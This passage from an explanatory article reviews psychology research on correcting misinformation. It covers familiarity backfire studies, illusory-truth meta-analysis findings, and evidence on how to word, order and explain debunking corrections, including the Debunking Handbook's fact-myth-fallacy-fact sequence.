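Pluviano and colleagues' 2017 study is probably the best published evidence for familiarity backfire. The researchers showed 120 people in Italy and the UK either vaccine myths paired with facts, an infographic about risks, frightening pictures of sick children, or unrelated healthcare advice. A week later, people in the myths-and-facts group believed more strongly than the advice group that vaccines have serious side effects and cause autism. They were also less willing to vaccinate a child.

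Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the experiment with 380 people in the UK. They used the original materials but asked seven questions about each outcome, whereas Pluviano and colleagues had analysed one. They also compared people's answers with their views before the intervention. A new group read only the myths, each labelled as a myth, which should have been the format most likely to backfire.

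No group's misconceptions ended up stronger than they were at the start, or stronger than those of the group given unrelated advice. The myths-and-facts sheet immediately reduced concern about side effects and belief in the autism link. After a week, its advantage over the unrelated advice was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The sheet had no reliable effect on willingness to vaccinate at either time.

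The researchers also found no backfire when they used only the original questions, or when they looked at parents of young children or the third of participants most opposed to vaccines. The groups of about 76 people were too small to rule out a slight effect, but an effect as large as the original one should have appeared. Vaccine hesitancy may also have been more common where Pluviano and colleagues recruited.

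Noisy measurement could explain some apparent backfire. In the replication, 20% of the people who read only healthcare advice, which was not intended to change their minds about vaccines, gave answers showing more concern about vaccines immediately afterwards than before. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, linked backfire rates to how consistently people answer the same question twice. A single question asked of 120 people is therefore a risky basis for discouraging people from correcting myths.

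### Claims marked as false at first reading

Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis is a broader test, covering 366 effect sizes and 31,184 participants from 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025. In some of these studies, participants received a cue that a claim was false when they first encountered it. The cue could be a label, a phrase such as "it is unlikely that", an unreliable source, or feedback given afterwards. Presenting a claim with such a cue is much like issuing a standalone correction, and the new claims in the test phase show how participants rate claims they haven't seen before.

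The average illusory truth effect was g = 0.43 without any cue and g = −0.18 with cues of falsity. The negative average means that people rated repeated claims as less true than new ones, which is the opposite of backfire. It comes from 40 effect sizes and does not adjust for other differences between the studies. When Ye and colleagues adjusted for those differences, the cues still reduced the effect substantially.

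However, the reversal applies to false cues as a group, not to "false" labels alone. For labels, the estimate was 0.04, from only five effect sizes, with a plausible range of −0.29 to 0.38. Estimates for the other kinds of cue ranged from −0.57 to −1.12. These are hard to reconcile with an overall average of −0.18, so their exact sizes deserve little weight. Still, they suggest that a bare label is a weak form of correction.

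The five effect sizes for labels are compatible with either a modest rise or a modest fall in belief, so they don't rule out some older findings. Skurnik and colleagues cite experiments by Gilbert and colleagues in 1990 and Begg and colleagues in 1992 in which repetition made statements more credible even though participants had learned at the outset that they were false. A one-word label may be easy to forget.

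Delay matters here too. About three-quarters of the effect sizes in the meta-analysis come from tests on the same day as the first reading, when people should still remember most of the cues. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review of ways to counter misinformation, describes backfire as uncommon but warns that people can still forget the "false" tag. Ecker and colleagues tested almost exactly that case, with a one-word correction, an unfamiliar myth and a week's delay. In two of their three experiments the correction did not strengthen the myth, and in the other it strengthened it by a third of a point on a ten-point scale.

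## How to word a correction

### From avoiding the myth to stating it once

*The Debunking Handbook Part 2* (Cook and Lewandowsky, 2011), part of a short free guide for people who correct myths, said that a correction should ideally "avoid mentioning the myth altogether". If it had to mention the myth, the headline should state the core fact, and certainly not the myth in big bold letters. *Misinformation and Its Correction*, a 2012 review by Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues, gave much the same advice.

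Cook and Lewandowsky took the flu-vaccine flyer as proof that the backfire effect was real, although the scores they relied on show only forgetting. They also cited the wrong paper for it, Skurnik and colleagues' 2005 study, which used no flyer.

By 2017 Lewandowsky had helped run two studies that found no familiarity backfire. In a post on the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World, he accepted that repeating a myth while correcting it is not necessarily harmful. But he thought it premature to call the 2011 advice wrong, because belief in corrected myths had crept back, which suggested that familiarity still had an effect. A correction might therefore backfire on people who barely paid attention to it, such as drivers half-listening to the radio. Ecker and colleagues later came close to testing this in an experiment with dot patterns and found no backfire.

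*The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by Lewandowsky, Cook and 20 colleagues, advises stating the myth once, directly before the correction, because one repetition helps people update their beliefs. It still warns against needless repetition.

Several of the 22, including Lewandowsky, Ecker and Swire-Thompson (the Swire of the 2017 study), ran the experiments behind the change. Lewandowsky and Cook revised their own advice, which counts in their favour but also makes independent tests more valuable. Other groups have now run a few.

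### Why stating the myth can help

Someone who thinks we use only 10% of our brains could read that people use all of their brain and not notice the contradiction. Stating the myth makes the contradiction hard to miss. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) describes an account by Kendeou and colleagues in which the myth brings the old belief to mind, so that it is still active when the reader gets to the correction. Noticing the conflict gives the reader a reason to revise the belief.

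The reader may also store the myth and the correction together, so that remembering one later brings back the other. But Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* that recalling an old claim also makes it easier to remember, so the claim may be harder to resist if the reader later forgets the correction.

Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky tested three ways of wording a retraction in 2017 with 60 undergraduates, as Tania Lombrozo describes in *Can Repeating False Information Help People Remember True Information?* The students read pairs of news stories, and in half the pairs the second story retracted something in the first. Some retractions gave only the new information, some also hinted that it replaced an earlier report, and some stated the earlier report in full. When the students later answered questions about the events,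 they relied on the false information most if the retraction had given only the new information, and least if it had stated both versions.

Challenger, Sumner and Bott (2022), in *COVID-19 myth-busting*, quote the wording for one story, about a wildfire. In the version without a reminder, students read only that lightning had started the fire. In the version with a reminder, they also read that earlier reports had blamed arson and that the authorities had ruled this out. This added an explicit denial as well as a reminder, and the denial may explain part of the benefit. The two are hard to separate in practice, since a writer can't rule out arson without mentioning it.

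Cameron, Roloff and colleagues (2013), in *Patient knowledge and recall of health information*, compared messages about flu with and without myths. Their recall analysis covered 87 people in four groups, who accurately remembered 4.49 statements on average. Recall differed between the groups, but people who read only facts did not remember more than those who read facts with myths, or facts with myths and refutations. The researchers concluded that combining facts, myths and evidence against the myths can increase knowledge. The support for this is modest, because each group had only about 22 people and the study measured memory instead of belief.

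Wahlheim and colleagues' study is a better test because it tracked belief for longer. Participants rated the accuracy of true and false headlines, such as "Virginia is the No. 1 recipient of federal dollars" (it was California), on a scale from 1 to 4. They then saw one of three corrections. One gave only the false detail, labelled as false, another gave only the true detail, and the third gave the false detail followed by the true one. Participants rated the headlines again straight away, and then after a week (351 people) or a month (369 people).

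Immediately after the corrections, the two formats that repeated the false detail had lowered belief more than the one that gave only the true detail. A week and a month later, belief was lowest among people who had seen both details, but the advantage over the next-best format was small (d = 0.21 at both delays). People were also better at recognising that a headline had been corrected if they had seen both details. But they had looked at those corrections for 16 seconds instead of 8, so the extra reading time may explain some of the difference.

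When participants did not confidently recognise that they had seen a correction, either on the same day or later, their belief in headlines corrected with only the true detail rose above its starting level. After a month, so did their belief in headlines corrected with only the false detail. This is weak evidence of backfire, because headlines whose corrections people fail to recognise may differ from the rest. But if it is backfire, it happened even when the correction left out the myth.

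### Fact, myth, fallacy, fact

Lewandowsky and colleagues recommend a four-step sequence. The table applies it to the claim that playing Mozart to infants raises their IQ, using details from Swire and colleagues.

| Step | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Lets the writer set the subject | The research behind the "Mozart effect" did not test babies or measure IQ. |
| Myth | Warns readers, then identifies the false claim once | There is a myth that playing Mozart to babies raises their IQ. |
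| Fallacy | Explains why people believed the claim and why it is wrong | A popular book misrepresented the research. A study that tested no babies can't show what music does to them. |
| Fact | Leaves readers with the truth | Playing Mozart to a baby will not raise its IQ. |

The opening fact should be short and concrete. If the truth is too complicated for that, Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest starting with why the myth is false. If the myth explained an event, the fact should give another explanation that is no more complex. Readers who learn that careless storage did not cause a warehouse fire still want to know what did, and may go back to blaming storage if they have no other explanation.

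The fallacy step should include the faulty reasoning as well as the claim, because readers may recognise the same trick elsewhere. Lewandowsky and colleagues give the example of arguing that climate has always changed naturally, so the present change must be natural too. They compare this to finding a murder victim and concluding that the person died of natural causes because other people have.

The sequence suits the climate myth better than the Mozart one. The climate correction can name human activity instead of natural change as the cause of recent warming, but the Mozart correction needs no alternative cause because there was no rise in IQ to explain. The last line of the example can only deny the myth, so it mentions Mozart and IQ again. This makes the rule about stating a myth once hard to follow exactly, but the evidence on backfire gives little reason to worry about one extra mention.

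### Whether the order matters

Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared formats in four experiments. In the first, 588 Americans read an article that cast doubt on climate science, followed by a correction of about 560 words that put the myth first, put the fact first, or left the myth out. The three groups' general views of climate change did not differ reliably. The myth-first group did worse on one question, which asked what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The correction gave the figure as 97%, but the myth-first group estimated 77%, compared with 89% for the fact-first group and 88% for the group that read only facts. This difference did not recur on the other measures.

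The second experiment used video lectures in an online course on climate change denial. Among 1,002 students, the average knowledge score rose from 4.31 to 4.56 out of 5, whether the myth or the fact came first. This was not a demanding test of whether order matters, because the students' scores were already high before the lectures.

The other two experiments used shorter corrections of myths about alcohol, animals, the brain, hypnotism and flu. When 99 people rated the myths immediately, every format had reduced belief and none was reliably better than the standard myth-first version. When 197 students rated them one or three weeks later, myth-first corrections had worked better than fact-first ones (p = .007), but no better than corrections with only facts. Differences between formats accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in belief. This rose to 28% when the researchers included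 myths they had left uncorrected, so correcting a myth at all mattered far more than how they arranged the correction.

The advantage for putting the myth first is better evidence against ending with the myth than against opening with a fact, as the 2020 sequence does. In the fact-first version, people read the explanation first and finished with a line such as "It is a MYTH that alcohol promotes sleep". In the 2020 sequence, the explanation and a second statement of the fact follow the myth. None of the four experiments tested the whole sequence.

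Challenger and colleagues at Cardiff University, who had no part in the Handbook, tested posters correcting 11 myths about COVID-19 on a sample representative of the UK in age and gender. People saw posters in one of three formats. The first asked a question and answered it ("Does the new COVID-19 vaccine alter your DNA? No"), the second gave only the fact, and the third gave the fact and then the myth. All the posters included an explanation. The main analysis covered 1,291 people, who rated the myths before, immediately after and about nine days after seeing the posters.

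Fact-only, fact-then-myth and question-and-answer posters all reduced belief in the myths, both at first and after nine days, with no overall difference between them. Among people who had strongly believed a myth, the fact-only posters worked less well at first than the other two, and the researchers found this again in a separate sample of 2,084. That disadvantage had gone after nine days. By then, the question-and-answer posters did better than the fact-then-myth posters for strongly held myths, but the evidence was weak (p = .031).

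Questions are also risky outside the laboratory, because people may read them and scroll past the answer. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite a study in which questions hinting at a conspiracy about the Zika virus were enough to make people believe in the conspiracy. They recommend putting the correction itself in the headline.

Clarity may matter more than order. Derek Powell and colleagues found that people who read facts about diabetes presented as "myths" did worse on a quiz than people who had read nothing, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *“Myth-Busting” Can Impair, Rather Than Correct, Consumers’ Health Knowledge*. The readers were confused about what was true. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that students who read a list made up entirely of myths later gave true claims on the same topic lower ratings than students who had read nothing did, perhaps because they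 assumed that everything about the topic was false. Including some true claims in the list would be an easy precaution.

Apart from any effect on memory, leading with the fact may make people more likely to engage with a correction. *Framing fact-checks as a “confirmation” increases engagement with corrections of misinformation* (2024), which covers four countries, reports that people engage more with fact-checks that confirm what is true than with ones that refute what is false.

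### What an explanation adds

In *The effectiveness of short-format refutational fact-checks*, Ecker, O'Reilly and colleagues (2019) tested whether a refutation is worth including instead of a one-word retraction when space is tight. They compared simple "false" tags with refutations of up to 140 characters, the old length limit for a tweet. The tags did not backfire, but the short refutations reduced the influence of the false claims more.

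Swire and colleagues found a similar benefit from three or four sentences of detail. The benefit was greatest after a long delay, perhaps because details give people more to recollect as their memory of the verdict fades. However, the detailed corrections repeated the myth less often than the brief ones, so the detail may not explain the whole benefit. Over the longer delays, the detail helped people aged 50 to 64 but not those aged 65 and over.

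A correction doesn't always need an explanation. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, a review of attempts to correct false beliefs about the brain, describes an experiment by Lithander and colleagues in which some people read a myth followed by "This statement is false". Others also read an explanation averaging 56 words. Belief in the myths fell by similar amounts in both groups, and the explanation gave no extra benefit a week or a month later.

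The reviewers call this result puzzling. One guess is that participants in a study about the brain trust whoever tells them a statement is false, whereas a sceptical reader of a social media post wants to know why. Most of the evidence, however, favours explaining why a claim is false. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites meta-analyses in which corrections worked best when they gave a detailed reason.

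### Myths that few people have heard

Lewandowsky and colleagues still advise leaving a myth alone if it is not spreading widely or is unlikely to cause harm. Their example is the claim that earwax can dissolve concrete. They suggest that communicators monitor such myths and prepare a correction in case they spread. They give three reasons for leaving these myths alone, some much stronger than others.

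The most convincing reason not to correct every myth is that time and money are limited. This reason doesn't depend on psychological experiments, and it fits Swire-Thompson and colleagues' conclusion that reaching the people who believe a myth probably matters more than perfecting the correction's format. However, it is hard to know early enough which myths will spread.

Lewandowsky and colleagues also worry about giving fringe claims undue exposure. Their concern can't mainly be familiarity backfire, since they concede that a correction does little damage even when it introduces people to a myth. But a correction can still draw attention to a claim, and some readers may pass the claim on without the correction. The experiments on standalone corrections don't rule this out, because they measured what readers believed, not what they told other people. The experiments also suggest that staying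 silent about an unfamiliar myth does little harm, since a one-word correction of such a myth had lost most of its benefit after a week. Silence would do more harm if readers were about to encounter the myth anyway.

The last reason is control of the agenda, because anyone who corrects a myth has to talk about a subject that someone else chose. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that publicising a vaccine's safety and success may do more good than rebutting a rumour about it. This is plausible, but they cite a book on political thought by the linguist George Lakoff rather than a test of the two approaches. The format experiments offer little support, since people who read the fact first generally did no better. But those experiments varied the order within a correction, and every group still read about the myth's topic. A proper test would compare a campaign that corrects the rumour with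 one that never raises it, and measure what people believe after they hear the rumour elsewhere.
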